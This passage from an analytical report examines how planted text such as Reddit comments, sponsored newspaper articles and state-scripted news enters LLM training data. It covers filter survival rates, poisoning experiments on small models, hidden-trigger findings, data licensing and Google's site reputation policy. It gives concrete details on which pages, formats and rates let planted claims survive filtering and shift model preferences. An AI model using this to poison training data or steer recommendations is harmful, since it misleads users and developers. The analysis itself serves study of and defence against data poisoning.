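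The 3.4 per cent hardly matters to a seeder who chooses pages instead of drawing them at random. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or 4 per cent. If the page is in English and the language filter removes only non-English pages, the chance is nearer 10 per cent. A page from a well-edited newspaper should survive filtering more often than the average page in the sample, which includes a lot of junk, but nobody has measured the difference.

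Other factors lower the estimate. The 3.4 per cent includes every page where the software detected a comment area, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a separate, larger sample, only 23 per cent of pages with comment areas accepted comments from people without an account. WordPress ran on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, which suggests that many are blogs and small sites. The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which would delete some planted comments before a crawler arrived. Comments loaded by a script would not appear in Common Crawl.

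Given these figures, the earlier guesses for the magnesium article also look too high. The guesses were that a crawled article had a 54 to 90 per cent chance of passing the filters, but the measured rate for English pages with comments is about 14 per cent. A competently written article is more likely to pass than a random page with comments, so its true rate probably lies in between. Lowering all the guesses by the same proportion would reduce every expected count but would not change the comparison between the newspaper and the company's own site.

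### The page matters more than the comment

The wording of a planted comment made little difference to its survival. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, against 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones, a gap Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve noticeably.

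One of the comments that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its page had a quality score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the topic's threshold of 0.00001. Thirty or forty words of nonsense under a long article barely change the classifier's average. The magnesium article's score depends on its own text, but a comment's score depends mostly on text someone else wrote, so seeders have a reason to prefer well-written pages.

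### Different extractors keep different pages

All these percentages come from one pipeline, and its first step, extracting text from web pages, already involves choosing whether to keep comments. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists an option that treats comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura, the extractor behind the FineWeb corpus, has a similar one. A curator can therefore keep or drop most of the web's comments by changing one setting.

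The choice of extractor also affects which whole pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawled pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied the same DCLM filters to each version. Only 39 per cent of the surviving pages did so with more than one extractor. On about 8 per cent of the domains they examined, at least four-fifths of the surviving pages came from a single extractor. A newspaper's wellness folder could therefore be well represented in one developer's corpus and nearly absent from another's. Pooling the three versions gave up to 71 per cent more training text without lowering test scores, so curators who are short of text have a good reason to do it. That would make all text, including placed text, more likely to be included.

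### Why advertisements fail

Automated advertising lets an advertiser buy space on thousands of reputable pages without asking their editors, but the advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies are mostly empty. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots on 330,567 pages. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty, and they found no text advertisements.

Some other crawlers run the scripts that fill these slots, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most slots filled this time, but three-quarters of them held a frame loaded from another company's server, and browsers hide the contents of such frames from the surrounding page. Only 5.6 per cent of slots put text into the page itself. Two-thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic links and the rest was stray program code, so none of it came from an advertiser.

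The result applies only to advertisements that an outside network chooses. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which reach the page as ordinary text, because the publisher controls them.

### Rewriting before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase them, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

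After rewriting, strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and a planted pattern of repeating the question word for word survived in 1.0 per cent. A claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against sabotage but poorly against marketing. It may even help marketers, because an encyclopaedic paraphrase removes the promotional tone but keeps the claim.

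### What planted text did to small models

Graf and colleagues then trained models from scratch on Dolma 3's web text with planted claims mixed in. The claims favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, with a separate model for each pair. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers that praised the favoured company on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 of the questions in training and kept 20 for testing.

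The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens and came in three formats: a transcript labelled as a user talking to an assistant, a question and answer marked Q and A, and plain sentences with no labels. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that praised the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models without planted text scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

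The table shows how many points the labelled transcripts added to that score, averaged over the three pairs. A base model has had only pretraining. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations, which here contained no planted claims.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% planted | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
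| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Base models shifted by up to about 20 points, and in the largest one, cutting the planted text a hundredfold removed less than half of the effect. The results in the first column can't show whether bigger models are easier to influence, because the bigger models also saw more planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the lowest rate the smallest model saw roughly 26,000 planted tokens and the largest about 520,000.

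Instruction tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. At the highest rate of planted text, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14 per cent. In the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, the amount of planted text no longer seemed to matter, although 20 questions per pair are too few to make much of gaps of two or three points. Plain sentences, the closest to what a seller would write, shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points. After tuning, that model scored 0.3 points below a clean one.

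All three rates are far above what one seller could expect. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is 59 million, or about 8,500 magnesium articles each repeated seven times. For some attacks, the number of documents may matter more than their share of the data, since Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger regardless of the model's size. But a claim about magnesium and sleep competes with everything else people have written on the subject, whereas a trigger is a rare string that has no other meaning in the corpus.

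### Whether the effect lasts in larger models

An earlier experiment gives less reason to expect tuning to solve the problem. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were planted. Some of the planted text favoured one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson, and some made false claims, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

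The models then went through instruction tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to produce the better of two answers. They still preferred the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts, and the effect showed no clear trend with model size. The planted text covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. If every model was trained on all 100, the text for each claim averaged about 0.001 per cent of the training text, the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried.

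The two teams used different tuning data and planted different numbers of claims, and neither tested which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues wrote their planted text as chats, in the formats of five existing chatbots, which probably made it easier for the content to carry over into a chatbot. The chat format cannot be the whole explanation, because the labelled transcripts in the later experiment also looked like chats and their effect still faded. The 7-billion-parameter model was also undertrained, on about 5 per cent of the text in a full run. It averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, against 63 per cent for the fully trained version. A model with little general knowledge may adopt planted claims more readily.

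Zhang and colleagues put their text directly into the training data, so they did not learn how much of it would have survived filtering. They expected most filters to pass plain claims, which are ordinary English. The later measurements support this, since most losses were due to the pages around the comments.

### State-scripted news in real corpora

In both experiments the researchers planted the text themselves. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for centrally written text that was already in a public corpus. China's Publicity Department writes articles that party and commercial newspapers must print. These articles are third-party content on a reputable host, though the department wrote them for human readers.

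They collected 530,694 such articles and 198,872 more from an official app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with any of these texts. About 3.1 million of 189 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword.

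Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were copies on other sites, so blocking every official outlet would have missed most of the text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian web text by topic as well as by domain. They reason that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates, so even ordinary pages repeat the state's view. Filtering by topic catches copies on other sites, but it probably also removes some independent writing on the same subjects.

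Waight and colleagues then tested the effect on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data. They pretrained it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same events, or random Chinese web text, then gave it ordinary instruction tuning in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less so.

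After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, and the one trained on random web text answered that it was. This is much stronger exposure than a real corpus would give, because the scripted articles came last and were not mixed with other text. The effect persisted after tuning, possibly because the tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese.

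Commercial models show signs of the same influence. They could complete between 3 and 10 per cent of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated news, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. As Waight and colleagues accept, each finding has other possible explanations, because nobody outside the companies can retrain the models without the state's text.

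State media's share of web text varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the FineWeb corpora against a list of state-run and publicly funded news outlets, from Russia's RT to the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.19 to 0.6 per cent of English pages, depending on the year, but 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages. A few outlets can make up a large share of the corpus in languages with little other text.

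The share of English state-media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The sharp rise at the end came largely from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers while the controlled ones stayed open. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. Repetition also adds weight, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. It holds 118 million state-media articles, while removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million.

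### Where brand recommendations form

State media have the advantages of volume, years of repetition and uniform wording. A company selling capsules has none of these, and its goal is more specific: it wants a chatbot to recommend its brand. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) traces where such recommendations form.

He asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to make recommendations and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand the models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. For example, they named Nike, Chrome and Delta most often but picked Brooks, Firefox and Singapore Airlines most often. The brand a model had named was among its recommendations 83 per cent of the time but was its final pick only 31 per cent of the time.

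Parikh traced the change through three open model families whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The candidate brands come from pretraining. The base version of Tulu 3 completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and one about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. Instruction tuning mostly did not change which brand the models picked from a fixed list. Preference training then shifted their picks towards the brand that the 102 models favour, by 24, 11 and 16 points in the three families.

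The preference data contains almost no brands. In the 260,000 pairs of answers used for Olmo 3, the brand the model eventually picked appeared three times in the better answers and once in the worse ones. Preference training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one Olmo 3 model went from saying pesto 5 per cent of the time to 67 per cent over the course of training. Parikh suspects that models learn a general taste from the other models that judge which answer is better. In a partial test of this, preference training moved Tulu 3 by 8 points towards the brands that its judge, GPT-4o, recommends.

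The stage-by-stage evidence comes from a single laboratory and isn't entirely consistent. When Parikh sampled answers from the smaller Olmo 3 model instead of reading its probabilities, its pick did not change until the reinforcement learning that follows preference training. When he asked the larger model directly, its pick had already changed during instruction tuning. His questions were also short and gave no details about the person asking.

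The newspaper article may help the magnesium company because a model cannot recommend a brand it has never encountered. Text that mentions the brand alongside advice about sleep may put it among the candidates. Making the brand more prominent than its rivals may not help much after that, because preference training tended to slightly raise brands that were less obvious to the base model. The company cannot influence preference training by publishing web pages, except perhaps through what the judging models learned in their own pretraining.

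Live search may not get around this. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it the 42 recommendation questions. It answered all of them from memory.

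## Platform data that arrives under licence

Graf and colleagues could measure their planted comments because Common Crawl and the Olmo 3 tools are public. Google and OpenAI now pay Reddit to deliver its text to them privately, so they don't need a crawler to find it. On its second-quarter earnings call, Reddit (2026) reported 26 billion posts and comments. Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl has fewer than 100,000 Reddit pages, so even at a generous 100 comments per page, it would contain at most about one in 2,600 of them. A complete feed would contain them all, including any from the magnesium company.

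### What Reddit has sold

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge large companies for its data. Other programs request Reddit's posts and comments through its API, and Reddit planned a premium version with higher limits and what Fortune (2023) quotes as "broader usage rights".

The first big contracts followed in January 2024. When Reddit filed to go public the next month, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, according to Fortune (2024). 404 Media cites a Reuters report from the same week that Google would pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit's text. OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024, which CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts at around $70 million a year and Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts at $60 million.

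Reddit's accounts show licensing only as part of "other revenue". *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this revenue was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent from a year earlier. If the press figures are right, Google and OpenAI pay $30 million to $33 million of that. Some of the rest presumably comes from buyers outside AI. Reddit's *Q4 24 Shareholder Letter* announced a licence for Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange and planned to build data products for the financial industry.

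It is unclear when the Google contract ends. Quartz (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, wrote in July that it was "ending soon" and that the two companies were discussing a renewal. On the call of 30 July, one analyst placed the renewals in "early 1Q". Another asked when the licensing question would be settled, but Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, did not answer that part of the question. The 2024 filing gives terms of at most three years. If Google's contract was one of those signed in January 2024, it had already run for two and a half years by the call and would end around January 2027.

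The Journal also reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access to its text for AI training. Reddit's shares fell 9 per cent that day. An analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI next year, and he replied that "the range of outcomes is wide". He described training, ordinary search links and Google's AI summaries as separate decisions. Reddit could therefore stop selling text for training and still appear in search. Neither Reddit nor Google has said whether Google would have to delete the text it already holds if that happened.

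Reddit is closing the free routes to its data. It began blocking most automated crawlers in 2024 and later blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from most of its pages. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped. Anthropic disputes the allegations. The case went back to a state court in March 2026, according to Redact, which sells a tool for deleting old posts. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit will end its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts, in November 2026 and its older public API in March 2027. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit is also testing a mode that shows pages only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping them. If all this goes ahead, companies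 with a contract will be almost the only ones that can lawfully collect new Reddit text in bulk.

### What a feed does to the checks

A licence arguably removes checks. Blocklists filter pages by address, but a developer who pays for Reddit's text has already decided to admit the site. A crawler's per-domain limits don't apply either. A buyer spending $60 million a year also has some reason to use much of what it bought, though this is a guess about how companies behave.

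Google and OpenAI have not said whether licensed text also skips their quality filters. A developer can run the same classifiers over a licensed feed as over a crawl, and the Olmo 3 team filtered even the academic papers it had chosen to include.

Huffman said buyers use the text for training, post-training ("to teach models how to talk"), grounding (looking up text to support an answer), and search indexing. Post-training matters most here because it uses far less text than pretraining, so a planted comment would make up a larger share of it. But buyers may choose that text more carefully, and may want it more for its tone than for its facts.

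The contrary argument is that a feed gives curators better tools than a crawl does. Google said in announcing its February 2024 deal that it would get structured access to Reddit's content and additional signals for understanding it. OpenAI's announcement named Reddit's Data API. The public version of that API attaches an author, a subreddit, a score and the time of any edit to each comment, and a program can look up the age and karma of the author's account. Curators of older corpora had some of this information too. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, got their scores from the Pushshift archive. But an archive only shows the data as it was when copied, while curators can query a live feed again for updates.

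This would help with several of the tricks described earlier. If a user adds an advertising link to a popular post, as in the r/biohackers example, a curator who knows when the post was edited can restore the original wording, if it was saved, or drop the post. If Reddit cancels forged votes, the curator can fetch the corrected score and reapply the threshold. A feed could also keep a pharmacist's correction attached to the comment it corrects.

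However, these fields are only as reliable as Reddit's detection. A forged vote that Reddit hasn't noticed looks the same in the feed as an honest one, and an account that a seeder has kept for four years looks the same as an ordinary user's. The fields also help only if the developer uses them.

| Matter | What the companies have said | What outsiders assume |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Structured and delivered in real time | Licensed text skips the blocklists and quality filters |
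| Use | Training, post-training, grounding, search index | Much of it ends up in pretraining |
| Metadata | Google receives additional signals | Curators use scores or account age to select text |
| Deletion | Reddit notifies licensees when users delete posts | Developers also remove spam that moderators find |

A feed is probably safer than a crawl for comments that Reddit catches, because the developer can learn of the removal, but probably worse for comments that Reddit misses, because they are almost certain to reach the developer. Outsiders also can't find out how many comments Reddit missed. Anyone can search Dolma or Common Crawl for a suspicious phrase, but only Google and Reddit can search Google's copy of Reddit.

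### LinkedIn, Medium and newspapers

Microsoft can get LinkedIn posts without buying them because it owns the site. In 2024 LinkedIn disclosed that it was using members' posts and profile data to train generative AI, and in November 2025 it extended the practice to Britain, the European Union and several other places it had previously excluded. The setting is on by default. Members can switch it off, but LinkedIn says this does not affect training already done.

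LinkedIn also has data that a crawler's text extractor would discard. If the founder of the magnesium company posts an article about sleep, LinkedIn has his job title and employer in the same database as the post. A curator there could use these to see that he sells the product he recommends. LinkedIn has not said that it does this. The models it described help members with tasks such as drafting posts, and a false claim about magnesium matters less there than in a chatbot that answers health questions.

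Medium has said since 2023 that AI companies may not train on its writers' work by default. Its chief executive asked for consent, credit and compensation, so Medium objects to the current terms but has not ruled out a sale. In September 2025 it joined Reddit and others in backing Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets publishers state their price and how they want to be credited. According to CJR, no major AI company had committed to honouring it by October 2025.

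Newspapers also license their text, and the announcements contain little about advertising. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp covers current and archived articles from named titles, including the Wall Street Journal and the Times of London, and excludes the group's other businesses, but the announcement does not mention sponsored articles. The Japanese newsletter writer アヨハタ (2026), in *RedditのGoogle契約は、売るほど自分の首を絞める構造だった*, cited an Adweek report that Anthropic had signed its first licensing deal, with the Associated Press, for election coverage. An article about insomnia, by any writer, would not obviously fall under that deal.

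When a deal covers a whole newspaper, which sections the licensed data includes probably depends largely on how the newspaper stores its pages. A crawler collects a section like CNN's Money, which ran on a separate copy of WordPress, along with the news, but an export from the newsroom's system would miss it. Such a section may also be left out for lack of rights, since a newspaper can license only text that it owns or has permission to resell.

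The magnesium company's single article is harder to keep out. If the newspaper loaded it into the same system as its reporting, the licensed data would probably include it. But the newspaper has to know which articles are sponsored to label them, so its system may well record this in a separate field. The developer would have to ask for that field, but passing it on would take almost no work, and it would be more reliable than any label a crawler could recover from the page.

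### Whether Reddit gains from clean data

Under a flat yearly fee, a planted comment costs Reddit nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. The fee is also small per post or comment. Reddit added about a billion of these between its first-quarter and second-quarter calls, a rate of roughly four billion a year. Ignoring the archive, Google's $60 million comes to about 1.5 cents for each new one, while one seller of fake upvotes charges two cents a vote.

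Reddit wants to change the flat fee. Its executives have floated a "dynamic" price that would rise as Reddit became more important to AI answers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by CJR and Sherwood News. They also want Google to encourage its users to post on Reddit, which would produce more text for later models. If AI citations bring no visitors, Reddit can earn from them only by charging for them. Huffman told investors in late 2025 that AI search was "not a traffic driver today", as AdExchanger reported, and *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) reports the same complaint a year later.

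A price of that kind would give Reddit mixed motives. Let $s$ be the share of planted text on the site, $c(s)$ the number of times AI systems cite Reddit, and $p(s)$ the price buyers will pay for each citation. Reddit's income is

$$R(s)=p(s)\,c(s)$$

and planted text lowers it only if

$$-\frac{p'(s)}{p(s)}>\frac{c'(s)}{c(s)}$$

In words, the price has to fall by a larger percentage than the citations rise. Marketers write planted comments to be cited, so $c$ may well rise with $s$. If removing them all cut citations by 5 per cent, Reddit would lose money unless buyers then paid at least 5.3 per cent more per citation. Reddit can count citations every day, but a buyer may learn about planted text only when a journalist or researcher exposes it, so the price would react late.

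That calculation leaves out most of Reddit's business. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and human users are Reddit's selling point to advertisers. On the July call, Huffman described them as "real people who have nothing to gain from you purchasing a product". Every comment the magnesium company plants makes that description less true and is also an advertisement Reddit wasn't paid for. These are stronger reasons to remove spam than licensing revenue, and Reddit (2026) counted bot verification among its product advances in the first quarter.

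The advertising motive doesn't lead platforms to remove everything a curator would want gone, though. Advertisers care whether people see a page, so a planted comment in a 2019 thread that hardly anyone reads does no visible harm to that business. But a model trains on that comment just as it does on any other text.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held 8.7 per cent of Reddit when Reddit filed to go public, a stake potentially worth $435 million (Robison, 2024). When OpenAI licensed Reddit's data three months later, the companies said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Intercontinental Exchange may be the more useful customer for everyone else, because traders who lose money by acting on faked enthusiasm for a share will probably complain.

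### Spam that Reddit finds later

Reddit says its licences protect users' right to delete their posts. When it sued Anthropic, its chief legal officer gave this as a reason to prefer contracts to scraping, and the complaint describes an automatic system that notifies licensees when a user deletes a post. The contracts are not public, and Reddit has not said publicly whether licensees must also discard comments that moderators remove as spam.

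A developer could do so anyway, and the benefit depends on timing. Suppose Reddit removes spam at a steady rate, so that the average planted comment it catches stays up for $m$ days, and a developer freezes a corpus containing the last $A$ days of text. If the developer deletes everything that Reddit has removed by then, the share of this spam left in the corpus is

$$\frac{1}{A}\int_0^A e^{-a/m}\,da=\frac{m}{A}\left(1-e^{-A/m}\right)$$

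where $a$ is a comment's age on the day of the freeze. With $m=10$ and $A=365$ (both invented), 2.7 per cent is left. If the developer also leaves out the latest 30 days, the share falls to about 0.15 per cent, at the cost of a twelfth of the year's text. A developer who stores each comment as it arrives and ignores later removals keeps all of it. None of this touches the spam that Reddit never catches.

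A deletion notice that arrives after the training data is frozen can still keep the comment out of the next model, provided the developer deletes it from its stored copy as well as from the corpus it is currently building. The notice can also keep the comment out of live answers, because a search index can drop a page the same day.

A finished model is much harder to correct. The developer could retrain it from scratch without the spam, but is unlikely to do that for a few thousand comments about magnesium. It could train the model further on correct answers, but experiments with instruction tuning have given conflicting results on how much of a planted preference survives. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have often restored the knowledge with a little extra training. Before trying any of this, the developer would have to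 discover that the spam had changed the model's answers.

A buyer of Reddit data has most of its leverage before it signs. It could insist on notices of spam removals as well as of users' own deletions. If the price depends on usage, it could also refuse to pay for citations of posts that Reddit later removes, so that Reddit would no longer gain in the short term from planted text. No known licence includes such a payment term.

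## Google's policy on site reputation abuse, 2024 to 2026

Google published the first version of its site reputation abuse policy on 5 March 2024, in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), after rented sections began to crowd its search results. The policy covered third-party pages that gave readers little value, were published with little or no oversight by the host, and were meant to exploit the host's ranking signals. Ranking signals are the measurements a search engine uses to order its results. Most of Google's signals apply to single pages, but some apply to a whole site, and the magnesium company would be renting those from the newspaper.

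Google gave site owners two months, until 5 May, to block such pages from its results. It exempted advertising features that a publication ran for its regular readers. It also allowed coupon sections if the publication got the codes directly from shops, but not if it got them from a white-label service, which supplies ready-made sections for other companies to publish under their own names.

### Closing the oversight loophole

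Enforcement began on 6 May 2024. In *Google begins enforcement of site reputation abuse policy*, MacLeod (2024) reports that USA Today, CNN and the Los Angeles Times disappeared from the results for "subway coupons" and other searches. Some hosts may have removed their pages before Google acted, and the search consultant Marie Haynes could not tell these hosts from the ones Google had penalised. The penalties were manual actions, meaning that a human reviewer decided to push part of a site down in the results or remove it. According to the online marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026), Google's search liaison described automatic detection as future work, and in September Google still had not built the policy into its ranking software.

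Under the March wording, a host could escape the rule by supervising the rented section. Over the following months Google reviewed cases that involved white-label services, licensing agreements and, as with Forbes Advisor, partial ownership. On 19 November 2024 Google announced that third-party content remained third-party however much the host was involved, and that it would not simply accept a host's account of who had produced it.

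In December Google added answers to site owners' questions about moving the pages. Moving them to another folder or subdomain of the same site could bring a wider penalty, and moving them to another well-known site could create the same problem there. Google accepted a move to a new domain with no reputation, but the old site was not to redirect visitors there, and any links to the new domain had to be "nofollow".

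Google extended its penalties to European sites in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) quotes a marketer who found that the white-label sections of Italian news sites had disappeared from Google's search results, with one exception.

### What the policy covers now

Google rewrote its guidance in August 2026. The policy now applies to third-party content that is on a host "mainly because of that host's already-established ranking signals". Google illustrates this with short examples and three longer cases:

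| Example | Google's view |
|---|---|
| An educational site carries sponsored reviews of payday loans, and their author distributes the same page to other sites | Breaks the policy |
| A medical site carries a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos" | Breaks the policy |
| A business publication carries an unsigned article promoting CBD oils, copied from a marketplace and not linked from any of its sections | Google would probably act |
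| A publisher runs a coupon section with a specialist partner, links to it from the home page and takes editorial responsibility for it | Google would probably not act |
| A freelancer writes original cooking articles with affiliate links for a news site | Google would probably not act |
| Press releases on a wire service, syndicated news, opinion columns | Allowed |
| An advertising feature that the publication promotes to its own readers | Allowed |
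| Posts on a forum, comments under an article | Allowed |

The last row means that this policy does not cover a seeder on Reddit. Google has a separate rule against user-generated spam, which covers spammy forum posts and blog comments.

In doubtful cases, a reviewer judges whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the main site. The reviewer considers four factors, none of them decisive alone: whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is noticeably worse, whether anyone takes responsibility for it as an author or editor, and whether the same text appears on other sites. This restores much of the defence that Google abolished in November 2024. The change applies worldwide, although a European dispute prompted it.

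The magnesium article would probably fail as it stands, because it has no reporter's name and no sign of an editor's involvement. The newspaper could improve its chances by naming an author and a responsible editor, labelling the article as advertising, linking to it from the health page and making sure that no other site had the same text. These changes would not make the claim about insomnia any truer, because the four factors test only whether the host takes responsibility for a page.

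Google's definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results. This change concerns the pages a model looks up when it writes an answer, not the pages it was trained on.

### What happened to the penalised sections

Outsiders cannot see manual actions, because Google reports them only to the site's owner. The best evidence is a sudden fall in one folder's search visibility just after Google sends out a batch of penalties. SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, tracks how prominently sites appear in Google's American results. In the days after 19 November 2024, its measure fell to zero for the Advisor, health and home improvement folders of the Forbes site.

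Figures for whole sites are less useful because they don't separate penalties from other causes of decline. On the same index, Forbes fell 63 per cent over 2024, from 174 to 65, but NerdWallet, which built its own reputation, fell 58 per cent, from 120 to 51. Google also changed its general ranking that year, and many review sites lost ground to forums such as Reddit.

The same problem affects traffic estimates. Growtika compared publishers' shopping and finance guides in February 2026, using data from Ahrefs:

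| Guide | Run by | Visits a month before the fall | Visits a month, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecutter | New York Times | 15.9 million (peak) | 8.0 million | –49% |
| The Strategist | Vox Media | 3.8 million (peak) | 0.66 million | –83% |
| Forbes Advisor | Forbes and Forbes Marketplace | 23.6 million | 2.3 million | –90% |
| Time Stamped | Time and Taboola, an advertising company | – | 0 (closed) | – |
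| AP Buyline | Associated Press and Taboola | – | 0 (closed) | – |

Growtika concludes that the dividing line is between guides that publishers write themselves and guides they rent out. The closures support this, but Wirecutter lost half its visits without renting anything out, and the Strategist did almost as badly as Forbes Advisor. Much of Forbes Advisor's loss might therefore have happened without any policy on site reputation. CNN Underscored fell below 1,000 visits a month but later returned to 1.26 million, so a penalised section can recover.

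Most of the Forbes fall came in September 2024, before the November penalties. BuzzStream's *The Rise, Fall, and Recovery of Forbes Advisor (Study)* puts the loss at nearly 20 million of 24 million monthly visits and attributes it to a manual action. PPC Land (2024) reported at the time that neither Forbes nor Google had commented. Ahrefs' *Who’s Winning Off The Back Of The Affiliate Publication Drops?* describes the affiliate sections of many well-known publications falling within days of one another.

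Glenn Gabe, a search consultant who writes at GSQI, had suspected that Google was enforcing the policy automatically against these sections. Google told him that it was not, and pointed to a system that detects when a section is "starkly different" from the rest of its site and stops giving it the benefit of the site's reputation. If this explains what happened at Forbes, Google used both of its remedies on Forbes Advisor, first removing the benefit of Forbes's reputation and then imposing a penalty.

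### Demotion and separation

The difference between the two is easiest to see with a simplified score. Google has not published its formula, but suppose that a page's position depends on

$$S=p+h$$

where $p$ is what the page earns by itself and $h$ is what it gets from its host. A manual action leaves both terms alone and subtracts a penalty $d$, giving $p+h-d$. Separation replaces the host's contribution with the section's own reputation $h'$, giving $p+h'$. The section loses $h-h'$, which is exactly the part it had borrowed.

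In an example with invented numbers, a page needs 60 points to appear among the first results. A newspaper's name adds 30 points, a penalty subtracts 100, and a newly separated section has no reputation of its own.

| Page in a rented section | Normal score | After separation | After a manual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful insurance guide, $p=65$ | 95 | 65 | –5 |
| Poor casino page, $p=35$ | 65 | 35 | –35 |

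Both pages appear at first. Separation removes only the casino page, while a manual action removes both. Separation therefore does less harm when a reviewer misjudges a good section, but it also penalizes no one, so a host risks little by renting out its name.

Google described separation as early as November 2024, when it said that separated sections had not been demoted or accused of spam. Its current guidance adds that a separated section keeps the main site's signals at first and gradually loses them as the ranking systems learn to treat it independently. A casino page then competes with other casino pages on equal terms. PPC Land calls this "a withdrawal of a subsidy" and notes that Google has not said how long it takes. A publisher could earn a fair amount before the signals are gone.

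### The dispute in Europe

Brussels Signal (2025) reported in April 2025 that four associations of European publishers had complained in a joint letter that Google's policy was cutting traffic to media sites. A German media company, ActMeraki, also complained to the European Commission. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. The Commission wanted to know whether the policy denied publishers the fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to Google's search engine that the law requires. *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

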